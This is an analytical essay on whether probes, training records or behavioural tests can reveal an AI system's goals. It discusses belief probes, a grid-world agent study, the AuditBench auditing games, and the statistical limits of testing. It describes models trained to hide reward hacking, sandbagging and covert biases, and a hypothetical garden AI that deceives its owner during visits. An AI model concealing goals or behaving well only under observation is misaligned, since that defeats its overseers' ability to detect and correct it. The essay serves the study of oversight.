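Researchers can't tell from the training record alone how any one of McCoy's 100 copies will behave. They have to test the copy or look inside it. Looking inside yields thousands of activations for every word of input, and the numbers alone don't show which, if any, relate to a goal. Researchers need an instrument to interpret the activations, and the obvious way to check it is to try it on systems whose goals they already know.

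This leads to an objection we can call the calibration argument. Researchers know the goals of the systems they test an instrument on either from how those systems behave or from how they were built. If researchers rely on behaviour, the instrument can at best reproduce their judgements from behaviour, and its readings seem to deserve no more trust than those judgements. If they rely on construction, someone must first have established that building a system that way gives it that goal, presumably by observing how such systems behave. Either way, the credibility of internal evidence seems to depend on behavioural evidence.

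This argument does not rely on premise 1, that to have a goal is to have certain behavioural dispositions. The argument is about how people could know a system's goals, so even someone who is sure that goals are inner representations has to answer it.

### How researchers make and check a probe

To make a probe, researchers run a network on many inputs, record the activations at a chosen layer and position, and attach a label to each recording, such as "true" or "false". They then train a small classifier to predict the labels from the activations alone. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

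p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where h is the list of activations, w is the list of the probe's weights and b is a constant. If there were only two activations, 2 and 1, with weights 1 and −1 and b = 0, the total would be 1 and the probability about 73%.

Researchers test the probe on examples it was not trained on. They also have to check that the probe isn't computing the answer itself. If the activations merely encoded a picture of a maze, a large enough probe could learn to solve the maze, and its success would not show that the network had represented a route. A linear probe is too simple to do this, but it will also miss anything the network encodes nonlinearly.

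A probe can pass these checks and still detect the wrong thing. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) describe their re-examination of an earlier probe that seemed to detect whether a language model took a sentence to be true. The probe was right more than 80% of the time on a set of common facts, but none of its test sentences contained a negation. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on other negated sentences, so the probe had not detected truth in general.

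### Information and use

Chalmers finds two kinds of principle in most philosophical theories of what an internal state represents. Principles of information concern what the state correlates with. If part of a network is active when a picture contains a cat and rarely otherwise, that is a reason to think it represents cats. Principles of use concern what the state causes. If making that part more active leads the system to talk about cats or look for them, that is another reason. Researchers found both kinds of evidence for one feature of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. Text about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it activated the feature, and when the researchers amplified it, the model talked about the bridge obsessively.

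An ordinary probe provides evidence only that a network's activations contain certain information. To get evidence that the network uses that information, researchers have to change the activations. In an experiment that Chalmers describes, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello and found that probes could recover which pieces were on which squares. When the researchers altered the activations so that a probe would read a white piece in place of a black one, the network made moves that suited a white piece.

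Experiments like this partly answer the calibration argument. The labels came from the board, and the intervention tested whether the network relied on the state the probe had found, so nobody had to judge what the original network was aiming at. But the researchers still had to watch outputs to learn the result, and they could recognise suitable moves only because they knew the rules of Othello. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that it is much less clear what to look for with beliefs in general. A model will do better with more true beliefs whether it is trying to inform people or to deceive them.

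A comparable experiment on a goal would take a delivery robot heading for the post room and change the state that supposedly represents its destination to the canteen, leaving its map alone. If the robot then planned a sensible route to the canteen, avoiding the same obstacles as before, the experimenters would have strong evidence that the state played the causal role of a goal. A functionalist could ask for little more evidence. A dispositionalist would say that the experimenters had found the physical basis of the robot's disposition to go to the post room, and could add that the altered robot was a different system.

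The information an internal state carries about the world is a worse guide to a system's goals than to its beliefs. A belief that there is a fire should occur more often when there is a fire, but a system that wants a fire may represent one precisely when there isn't one. This is one reason Chalmers doubts that probing extends to goals in any obvious way without independent information about what the goals are.

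This is an obstacle to building the thought log he imagines. A list of active concepts isn't enough, because "kill" and "humans" could both be active in a system that aimed to kill people and in one that aimed to avoid it. Ideally, the log would also show the reasons for each attitude and the mechanism behind it. And it would have to include goals nobody expected, but a probe detects only what its makers thought to label.

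Sparse autoencoders avoid part of this problem because they pick out features before anyone labels them. In the Claude 3 Sonnet research, Claude itself interpreted the features, and just under half seemed interpretable. Chalmers thought it unclear from the published results whether any features corresponded to goals.

### Four conditions on a belief

Measurements of beliefs are easier to calibrate than measurements of goals because researchers can label a sentence true or false without first knowing what the model believes. Herrmann and Levinstein also think researchers have a special reason to look inside language models for their beliefs. Economists can find out what people believe by offering them bets, much as a small reward for a correct guess could separate the two file-deleting systems described earlier. But a language model can't receive the money, and nobody knows whether it would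 care about it.

"Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs" proposes four conditions that an internal state should meet, each to a reasonable degree, before researchers call it a belief. It should be accurate on subjects where the model ought to know the truth. It should be coherent, so that the model doesn't represent both a sentence and its negation as true, and rewording a sentence makes no difference. It should be uniform, meaning that the same method of reading it works for cities, numbers and job applicants. The model should also use it in producing its output. Suppose a model is asked whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If researchers change its internal state so that it represents "umbrellas keep people dry" as less true, and it then recommends the newspaper instead, they have some evidence that the model uses that representation.

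Accuracy alone is not enough, because researchers can only use sentences whose truth is well settled. Such sentences also tend to be easy to verify online and widely believed, so a measurement could be tracking either of those properties instead. Coherence doesn't rule this out, since what most Westerners believe is also fairly consistent. Herrmann and Levinstein cite some evidence against uniformity. One study found that the pattern of activations separating true from false statements about cities differed between positive and negative statements.

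Coherence, uniformity and use have natural counterparts for goals. Coherence, for example, would generally require a system that prefers one outcome to a second and the second to a third to prefer the first to the third. Accuracy has no counterpart, because there is no list of goals that every capable model ought to have. Researchers could label examples by the goals they assign in prompts, but a probe trained on those labels might detect only the presence of an instruction. It could miss a goal that the model had acquired in training, or wrongly indicate a villain's goals in a model that was only playing a villain for one conversation.

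### An agent's map and its plans

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined behavioural tests with probes for an agent's beliefs and plans. The agent was GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI language model. It received a grid drawn in text and chose one move at a time to reach a goal square. About 97% of its moves were the best available on the smallest grids (7 by 7 squares), and about 79% on the largest (15 by 15). Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

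The agent was also attracted to useless objects. When Arghal and colleagues added a key that opened nothing, the agent picked it up in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of the agent's mistaken moves were towards the key. They suggest that the model learned from games to associate keys with progress.

A mistaken move has at least two possible explanations. The agent may not have been trying to reach the goal square at that point, or it may have been wrong about where things were. To distinguish these, the researchers trained a nonlinear probe to recover the contents of each square from the model's activations. It classified roughly 70–75% of the squares correctly, compared with 39% for a linear probe on the 11-by-11 grids. The decoded maps were imprecise, but even on the largest grids they placed the agent and the goal less than two squares from their true positions on average. The researchers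 then worked out the best moves on these maps. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid would have been correct on the decoded one.

The calibration argument leaves out this use of internal evidence. The labels for the map came from the grid, not from the agent's moves or any opinion about its goals. Yet the map can change what the moves show about the goal, just as the missing bishop did for the chess program.

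The 58% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, though. On an open grid with the goal diagonally ahead, two of the four possible moves are equally good, so a mistaken move would often fit even a map with random errors. In mazes without loops, where only one move is best, the figure fell to 37%. The agent's moves also fitted the real grid slightly better than the decoded one (about 87% against 82.5%). If the decoded map were what the agent believed, and the agent acted on its beliefs, its moves should have fitted the decoded map at least as well. Arghal and colleagues think that choosing only the most likely square for the agent and for the goal discards the model's uncertainty. The fit improved when they allowed several candidate squares, but allowing more candidates makes almost any move easier to justify.

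Researchers used a second probe to predict the agent's next ten moves. Its labels were the moves the agent went on to make, so the calibration argument does apply to it. After the model had written out its reasoning, the best version predicted the next move correctly 66% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Before the reasoning, next-move accuracy was only 41.5%, but the probe was better at predicting longer sequences. It got the first five moves all correct in about 7% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The map's accuracy, unlike next-move accuracy, fell from 75% before the reasoning to 60% after it. The results can therefore depend on when researchers take the reading.

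These results don't establish that the model used either the map or the plan. Arghal and colleagues replaced the model's activations with those from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. The model's moves changed only when they replaced activations at every layer at once, and only at the part of the prompt describing the grid or just before the model gave its move. Replacing every layer's activations for the description of a grid is close to showing the model a different grid, so it doesn't identify a particular state that guides the moves.

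The researchers also told the agent which square to reach. In the probe's labels, "goal" referred to that square, so finding that square in the activations is evidence that the model represented its location. The evidence that the model was trying to get there still came mainly from its moves.

### Labels taken from training

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, took their labels from how someone had produced each system. In their simplest experiment, they generated thousands of small environments with ten states each. For half of them, they chose rewards at random and calculated the best policy. For the other half, they chose the policy itself at random. They then trained a classifier to tell the two kinds of policy apart and used its answer as a measure of goal-directedness:

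G(π) = P(optimised | π) / (1 − P(optimised | π)).

If the classifier gives an 80% probability that a policy came from optimising a reward, the score is 0.8/0.2 = 4, meaning the policy is four times as likely to arise that way as by the other method. The most useful clue was how often a policy stayed where it was. Optimised policies did this less often.

The classifier's labels came from how the systems were built, but its input was the policy, so it learned to interpret behaviour. Researchers usually do the reverse and use behaviour to interpret internals. This case also shows that behavioural tests need calibration, because a tester who infers a goal from a series of actions relies on some view of what systems with that goal do.

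Xu and Rivera next trained classifiers on policies for a simulated taxi. The classifiers learned to separate policies trained on frequent rewards from those trained on rare ones. But when Xu and Rivera changed 70 to 80 of a policy's actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops, the classifiers' score for that policy hardly changed. They took this as evidence that the classifiers were responding to something else, such as how often the taxi stayed still.

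One study trained copies of the language model Llama-2-7B on mathematics problems, scoring some on every word of each answer and others on only one word chosen at random, by analogy with frequent and rare rewards. A classifier trained on the copies' activations to tell the two kinds apart also worked on copies trained with a different set of problems. It placed copies scored on ten words between the two kinds.

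This probably had little to do with goals. The program picked the word at random, so both kinds of training favoured the same predictions on average and differed mainly in how much feedback each example gave. The classifier may have detected only that difference. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that using training methods as labels assumes that some methods produce goal-directed systems, which is the hypothesis they wanted to test.

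Rajcic and Søgaard had even less success with weights. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks, and then trained probes to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard concluded that goals are not directly encoded, because too many different sets of weights can serve the same goal.

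That conclusion is too strong. The weights determine everything a network does, so someone could have identified each network's task by running it on examples of both, unless networks trained on one task could also do the other. The experiment shows that these probes could not extract the information from the weights, and it is a good reason not to expect a probe made for one network to work on another. Arghal and colleagues avoided this difficulty by training and using their probes on the same model.

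### Finding what developers have hidden

In an auditing game, one group of researchers trains a model to have a hidden objective or behaviour, and other people, who don't know what it is, try to find it. In one 2025 game, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue and conceal a reward-hacking objective, then gave four teams different access to the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found the objective. Four results are too few to separate the value of each kind of access from the skill of the team that had it. In another 2025 game, run by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, behavioural access alone was not enough to identify models that were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests of ability.

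People can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI investigator, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and made 56 models for it to examine, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours resemble goals, such as steering conversations so that users become emotionally attached, or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, while others, such as flattery, are more like habits. The researchers implanted them using either sample conversations or documents describing the behaviours, then trained the models not to admit to them.

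The investigator made ten guesses at the end of each run, and a run was successful if any of them was right. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58%, and it was a behavioural one. Another model wrote a wide variety of text for the target to continue outside the usual chat format. Tools that used the target's activations helped only with the easiest targets:

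| How researchers implanted the behaviour | How they trained the model not to admit it | Average effect of internal tools on success |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Good examples only | Rose from 40% to 47% |
| Sample conversations | Good examples only | Almost none |
| Documents | Good and bad examples | Fell by 3.5 percentage points |
| Sample conversations | Good and bad examples | Fell by 3.8 percentage points |

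The activations may still have contained the information. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the answers that the tests expected. A sparse autoencoder picked out features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. A more capable investigator might have done better. Some internal tools, however, were misleading. When the researchers steered models towards honesty, the models often falsely confessed to misbehaviour, and the success rate dropped to 22%.

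Where internal tools did help, they mainly helped the investigator decide what to ask. One group of models was sceptical about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. For one of these models, the investigator found this bias in 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone, in 8 with a sparse autoencoder and in 14 with an activation oracle, a model trained to describe another network's activations in words. The autoencoder's features pointed to regulation as a topic, and the investigator then questioned the model until the bias appeared. Two behavioural tools did slightly better, each leading the investigator to the bias in 15 runs.

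Behavioural tools can also recover evidence about training. Some models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. None of the internal tools exposed this. But when the investigator had the models write the user's side of a conversation, they produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, as in their training data. The investigator then compared how the models treated people from different companies, and found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models given the easier form of training against admitting it.

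Models like these seem to provide labels that don't come from observed behaviour, which the calibration argument says nobody has. The researchers knew what each model was hiding because they had put it there. But training doesn't always instil what developers intend, as the CoinRun agent showed, so Sheshadri and colleagues also checked every model in 50 scenarios designed to bring out its behaviour. If a model had shown its behaviour in none of them, they would presumably have concluded that the training hadn't worked, so the labels still depended on behaviour.

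The reply still has some merit. A model's makers know where to look, so a probe calibrated on their knowledge could add to the auditors' tests by detecting a tendency that never appeared in them. But the probe might not work on goals that nobody deliberately implanted. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that goals implanted by narrow training may leave clearer traces than goals that develop more diffusely during ordinary training.

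### Behaviour across different settings

Friedman and Duede argue that better probes won't solve the problem unless researchers also study behaviour in many different settings. Their distinction between belief and acceptance is a problem for Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions, because an internal state that met them could be acceptance rather than belief. A barrister who merely accepts that her client is innocent will still act on that assumption, apply it to many topics and try to be consistent about it. Friedman and Duede think that designing a set of labelled examples to train a probe to tell belief from acceptance would be a research project in its own right.

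When Claude writes a rhyming couplet, it represents possible final words before it reaches the end of the line. In one case it settled on "hat", but "cat" continued to influence what it wrote. The philosopher Williams took this as a sign that Claude was not committed to "hat" in the way that intentions require. Friedman and Duede reply that people with firm intentions also keep a backup plan, and may carry out the first plan in a way that keeps the second possible. The influence of "cat" is therefore consistent with Claude either having or lacking an intention to write "hat".

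Friedman and Duede take their model for a better method from neuroscience. When certain electric fish meet, they alter their electric fields to avoid interfering with each other. Scientists studied this response by applying signals to the whole fish. They realised only after watching fish catch prey that signals across the whole body were mostly communication, while prey produced local signals. When they applied local signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed. For language models, Friedman and Duede suggest varying the model's training, its standing instructions, the prompts, the tools it can use and how much of the earlier conversation is available to it.

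The fish research gives a good reason to study behaviour first, but it doesn't support the idea that internal evidence only repeats what behaviour shows. The scientists learned which signals to try by watching the fish hunt, and the filtering mechanism was a further discovery. Friedman and Duede accept that work on internal mechanisms is worth doing, though they don't expect it to provide the largest part of the explanation.

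### When an instrument corrects its standard

An instrument can become more trustworthy than the standard people first used to check it, contrary to what the calibration argument assumes. Thermometers are an example. People first had reason to trust them because the readings rose when things felt hotter. But if someone puts one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then both in lukewarm water, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. A thermometer gives the same reading on both sides of the bowl, and people now trust it over touch. They were entitled to change their standard because different thermometers gave matching readings, and steady ones for melting ice and boiling water, while touch gave conflicting results for the same water.

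Medical tests work in a similar way. Doctors might check a test for a virus on patients with obvious symptoms, then use it to find infected people who have none. They would be wrong to dismiss those results just because the test was first checked on people with symptoms.

Herrmann and Levinstein hope to do the same with beliefs. They would start with settled facts that a capable model should know, and once they had a probe that reliably found true beliefs, they would use it to look for false ones. If its reading then disagreed with the truth, they would conclude that the model was mistaken, not that the probe was faulty. That conclusion is reasonable only if the probe also passes other tests. Otherwise a false belief and a faulty probe would look the same, as they can in the decoded maps of Arghal and colleagues.

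Goal probes are far from meeting this standard. The closest equivalent to melting ice might be a set of systems whose goals are the same under every theory, such as a chess program that searches explicitly for checkmate, plays to win in every position and learned to do so by being rewarded for winning. Few systems are that uncontroversial, and language models with hidden goals are not among them. Different instruments also give different results. In AuditBench, the tools differed greatly in which behaviours they helped to find, and one prompted false confessions.

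If the instruments improved, it could be reasonable to trust a probe over a run of good test results. Suppose a probe had correctly identified hidden goals in many kinds of model, including goals that ordinary tests had missed and that later became obvious from the models' behavior. If it then indicated a hidden goal in a new model that had behaved well, that would be a reason to distrust the tests. A dispositionalist can agree, because the reason for trusting the probe would be that it had predicted how models later behaved.

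Calibration can't validate the probe beyond that point without a theory of what goals are. Suppose the probe indicated a harmful goal in a model that would behave well in every possible circumstance, such as the network whose harmful part always switches itself off. To check this reading, researchers would need earlier cases of the same kind, correctly labeled. A representationalist might label those cases "harmful goal" because of what was inside the networks, and a historical theorist might do so because of how the networks were trained. A dispositionalist would label them all "no harmful goal" and conclude that the probe was wrong.

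## Whether predicting untested behaviour by another route is different evidence

Suppose the dispositionalist is right that a model which would behave well in every possible circumstance has no harmful goal, whatever a probe indicates. Internal and training-based evidence can then bear on a model's goals only by predicting what the model would do. Adam Shimi described looking inside a system in much this way, as a more efficient means of extrapolating its behaviour. Efficiency is the only advantage in the many circumstances where testers with enough time and money could learn the same things from behaviour. In some of the most important circumstances, no amount of time or money would let them do so.

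### What a clean test record shows

Suppose testers draw n situations at random from a large pool, and a model passes in all of them. If it would fail in a proportion π of the whole pool, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − π)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with the results, at the usual 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a paper about small medical trials, gives it as

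π = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a model passes all n tests, and n is more than about 30, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is close to 3/n. For example, if a model passes 3,000 tests, the testers can be 95% confident that it would fail in fewer than one in 1,000 of the situations in the pool the tests were drawn from.

The bound assumes that the testers would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to combining the results of medical studies, says that anyone who reads that a drug caused no serious harm should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long.

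One failure in 1,000 can also be far too many, because a billion requests would then produce a million failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of prompts, while language models in public use answer billions a day. To lower the bound to one in a billion, testers would need about three billion passes.

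Testers can do better than this if they record more than whether the model passed. Jones and colleagues measured each prompt's probability of producing a harmful output, which is often above zero even when the model refuses on nearly every run. They took the ten highest probabilities, fitted a line to them on a suitable scale, and extended it to larger numbers of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method also predicted fairly well how likely a model was to choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions under untested instructions.

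So behavioural evidence can itself predict untested behaviour. But Jones and colleagues assumed that the new prompts came from the same source as the old ones and did not study what happens when the source changes. The rule of 3/n has the same limitation, because a random sample is informative only about the pool it came from.

Testers can't draw from a pool that includes everything a model might meet. This is a problem whatever the pool's size, since a poll of 1,000 voters is about as accurate for a large country as for a small one. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, possible prompts of 100 tokens. Someone who had tried a billion a second since the universe began would have tried fewer than 10²⁷. Most of the untried prompts are gibberish, but they include every short description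 of a situation that nobody has thought of yet.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, analyses models that behave badly only under a condition that is rare in tests but common in use. One example is a self-driving car tested mostly in dry weather and then used where it snows. If the condition occurs in one test in a million, 10,000 random tests have a 99% chance of missing it. Srivastava proves that when testers can expect to meet the condition rarely or never, no method that uses only outputs can reliably estimate the harm in use for every such model. Choosing each test based on earlier answers does not remove the problem. The proof concerns the worst case, in which the model's outputs give no sign of the condition until it occurs, and Srivastava does not claim that ordinary trained models are like this.

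### Circumstances that nobody can test

The car's developers could have driven it in snow. It is harder to test what an AI system would do with a real chance to act without correction, for example if it controlled the only systems that could shut it down. Its developers can't give it that chance without taking the risk they are trying to measure.

Testers could write an imitation of the input the system would receive in the real situation. An exact copy would be a perfect test, but nobody has one, because the real input might include months of the system's own notes, messages from people and other AI systems, and news of events that haven't happened yet. An imitation without these details is a different input, and the network might respond to it differently even if it did not recognise it as a test.

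Developers also can't give the system the real opportunity several times and count the failures. With a single trial, the exact formula gives 1 − 0.05 = 0.95, so even if the system behaved well, the result would be compatible with any failure rate up to 95%. If it behaved badly, there might be no second trial. If the developers were still in control afterwards, they could run the network on the recorded input as often as they liked, but they would have needed the answer before they gave the system the opportunity.

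In cases like this, it is misleading to call internal evidence an easier route to the same prediction, because there may be no way to test the behaviour directly. A surveyor can find the width of a river by measuring angles from one bank, which is less work than stretching a tape across. Astronomers use a similar method to find the distance to a nearby star, which nobody could measure with a tape. The result is still a distance, just as a prediction from a network's internals is still a prediction about behaviour.

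### What a probe can add

Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that a model has a harmful goal that shows only in circumstances they can't test. Of 1,000 such models, we would expect 100 to have the goal. Those 100 would all pass the tests, because the goal does not show there. If the other 900 pass too, a model that passes still has a 10% chance of having the goal, and running ten times as many tests of the same kind would not change that.

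Young (2025), in *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion*, illustrates this with a garden. Its owner wants a variety of native plants, but the AI system tending it aims to do as little work as possible, which means growing only grass. Whenever the owner visits, the system puts in native flowers, then lets the grass take over again. The owner sees only what the system does under observation, so a hundred announced visits are no more informative than one. Young recommends checking at unpredictable times, which would reveal what the system does between visits but not what it would do in circumstances that have never occurred.

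Now suppose the developers have a probe that detects such a goal in 90% of the models that have it and gives a false alarm for 5% of those that don't. Among the 1,000 models, it gives an alarm for 90 of the 100 with the goal and 45 of the 900 without it. Of the 135 alarms, 90 are correct, so an alarm raises the probability of the goal from 10% to about 67%. Of the 865 models with no alarm, 10 have the goal, so the absence of an alarm lowers the probability to about 1.2%.

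A dispositionalist can accept every step of this calculation. On their view, the alarm has raised the probability that the model would act harmfully in the untested circumstances to 67%. The tests could not have done so, because models with and without the disposition gave the same results.

The calculation depends on error rates that researchers would have estimated from other models. Suppose the probe actually detects only 20% of goals in models of this kind. It would then give no alarm for 80 of the 100 models with the goal and 855 of the others, so the probability of the goal after no alarm would be 80/935, or about 8.6%. Developers who trusted the 90% figure would think they had almost ruled out the goal, when they had learned very little. An alarm would still be worth taking seriously, since 20 of 65 alarms, or about 31%, would be correct. Overestimating the detection rate would therefore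 make developers underestimate the probability of the goal after no alarm by a factor of about seven, but overestimate it after an alarm by a factor of only about two.

Detection may be poor in these cases because a network has activations only while it is processing an input, and researchers can't supply the input from a circumstance they can't reproduce. A probe can detect the goal only if it leaves a trace when the network processes other inputs. It might do so if, for example, the model regularly checked whether it had a chance to act on the goal, because the checking could show in its activations even when there was no chance to act. If the goal stayed inactive until the chance arose, the probe would have nothing to detect. Researchers can examine the weights and the training record without running the network, but they know less about how to find a goal in weights, and a training record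 may fit several goals.

### Errors with different causes

If a doctor suspects that a patient is drinking heavily and he denies it, a blood test would be more useful than a second denial. The test isn't perfect, but the patient can't choose what is in his blood the way he can choose what he says.

The same reasoning applies to AI systems. A system that aims to pass a behavioural test will choose outputs that pass, and the testers can judge it only by those outputs. But the system may not control the activations that produce them, and its developers compiled its training record before the test. Its choice of outputs can therefore make the test misleading without making a probe or the training record misleading in the same way.

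The value of a second source depends on whether it makes different mistakes. Suppose the probe has given an alarm, and the developers then use another method with the same error rates. If the two methods' errors are independent, the second gives an alarm for 81 of the 90 models with the goal and about 2 of the 45 without it, which raises the probability that a model with both alarms has the goal from 67% to about 97%. If the second method is another probe that makes the same mistakes, it gives an alarm for all 135 models again and the probability stays at 67%.

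Sources of evidence may not fail independently, since one cause can make several of them misleading at once. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) considers this problem for methods of making AI systems safe. It concludes that researchers should find out which failure modes the methods share, and prioritise new methods that are unlikely to fail when the leading ones do. The same advice makes sense for evidence about goals. A probe with only 20% detection can still raise developers' credence from 10% to 31%, while a further thousand tests of the kind the model has already passed would not change it.

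### Internal measurements on new kinds of input

All this assumes that internal measurements can predict behaviour on inputs unlike those researchers used to develop them. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* for a simpler behaviour, whether a language model would answer correctly. They mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model from 2024.

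In one of their five tasks, the model had to finish sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The right answer is the name that appears only once. The researchers then changed the sentences in ways that should not matter, such as swapping in names from another language or rewording the whole sentence. Accuracy fell from 98% to 83% with the new names and to 71% with the new wording. The researchers wanted to know whether anything could show which answers would be wrong.

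Huang and colleagues compared three main measurements. The first was the probability the model gave to its own output, which is behavioural evidence. The second was an ordinary probe, trained on activations at the end of the prompt to tell right answers from wrong ones. The third used what researchers already knew about how the model does the task. On familiar sentences, part of the model's activations records whether the answer is the first name or the second. The team took that part from the model's processing of a new sentence and inserted it into its processing of familiar ones. If the model then gave the name in the corresponding position, they inferred that it was handling the new sentence in its usual way and would get it right.

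Each measurement's score was how often it would rank a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. On familiar sentences, the output probabilities scored about 0.94, the ordinary probe 0.82 and the mechanism-based method almost 1. With names from another language, the output probabilities fell to 0.77 and the probe to 0.61, but the mechanism-based method still scored almost 1. With reworded sentences, the probe fell to 0.44, which is worse than guessing.

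Across the five tasks, Huang and colleagues tried ten kinds of change, and the method based on the mechanism gave the best predictions for eight of them. Its advantage was smaller where researchers understood the mechanism less well. On ordinary exam questions covering many subjects, for example, it did no better than predictions from the output probabilities.

A probe can pick up any of the many features of a network's activations that may happen to correlate with correct answers on familiar inputs. The results favour features that the network uses to produce its answers, which are a better guide when the inputs change. For goals, this suggests that researchers should trust a measurement more if they have also shown that the state it detects helps to produce the system's actions.

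However, the experiment does not show as much as the developers in the example need. It concerned correct answers to short questions, and nobody has an equally good account of the mechanism behind a language model's goals. Huang and colleagues could also run the model on the new inputs, so their method did not have to predict behaviour in a situation nobody could reproduce.

### How much the dispositionalist can still say

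A dispositionalist might reply that nothing here goes beyond behaviour. In *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, Shimi points out that even a purely structural definition of goal-directedness would restrict the structure so that the system behaves in a certain way.

Behaviour is also the only way to check whether the prediction was right. If Arghal and colleagues are right about why useless keys attracted their grid-world agent, someone who knew its training data could have predicted what it would do when one of two equally short routes to the goal passed a key. But they had to run the agent to find out that it picked up the key 67% of the time.

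Internal evidence also rests on extrapolation. Behavioural testers assume that a model will act in new circumstances much as it did in old ones, and people who use a probe assume that the model resembles the ones researchers used to check the probe. The rule of 3/n applies to those checks too. Suppose a probe detected the hidden behaviour in all 56 models that Sheshadri and colleagues built for AuditBench. If each model counted as a separate trial, the probe could still miss about 5% of similar models. But the models had only 14 behaviours between them, and if each behaviour counted as one trial, the figure would be about 19%. Neither figure would apply to a model whose goal had developed in some other way. This kind of extrapolation can fail badly. Huang and colleagues found that the ordinary probe did worse than the output probabilities on reworded sentences.

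These are good reasons for caution about probes, and the first also supports keeping step 3 of the argument, the claim that internal and training-based evidence only predicts unobserved behaviour. But they do not show that such evidence merely saves testers some trouble. A forecast based on test results can also be confirmed only by behaviour, so the need for confirmation does not favour either source. With either source, people who have to act before the event can check only whether the method has predicted well elsewhere, as engineers do when they judge whether a bridge will survive a flood larger than any on record.

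The two extrapolations are also open to different doubts. If developers suspect that a model has a goal that shows only in untested circumstances, they already suspect that those circumstances differ from the tested ones in the way that matters, so the model can't remove the suspicion by passing more tests. But they may have separate reasons to think that the model resembles those on which a probe has worked, such as similar training.

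Which extrapolation to trust more depends on the circumstances. For predicting how a system will handle a customer's request next week, a large sample of how it handled last week's requests is probably a better guide than any existing probe for goals. No such sample exists for a system's first real chance to act without correction, so developers would have to rely on an imperfect simulation of that situation, an imperfect probe and whatever they knew about the system's training. If the tests found no problems but the probe then signalled one, a dispositionalist could not dismiss the probe's result by saying that only behaviour matters, because the result would be evidence about how the system was going to behave.
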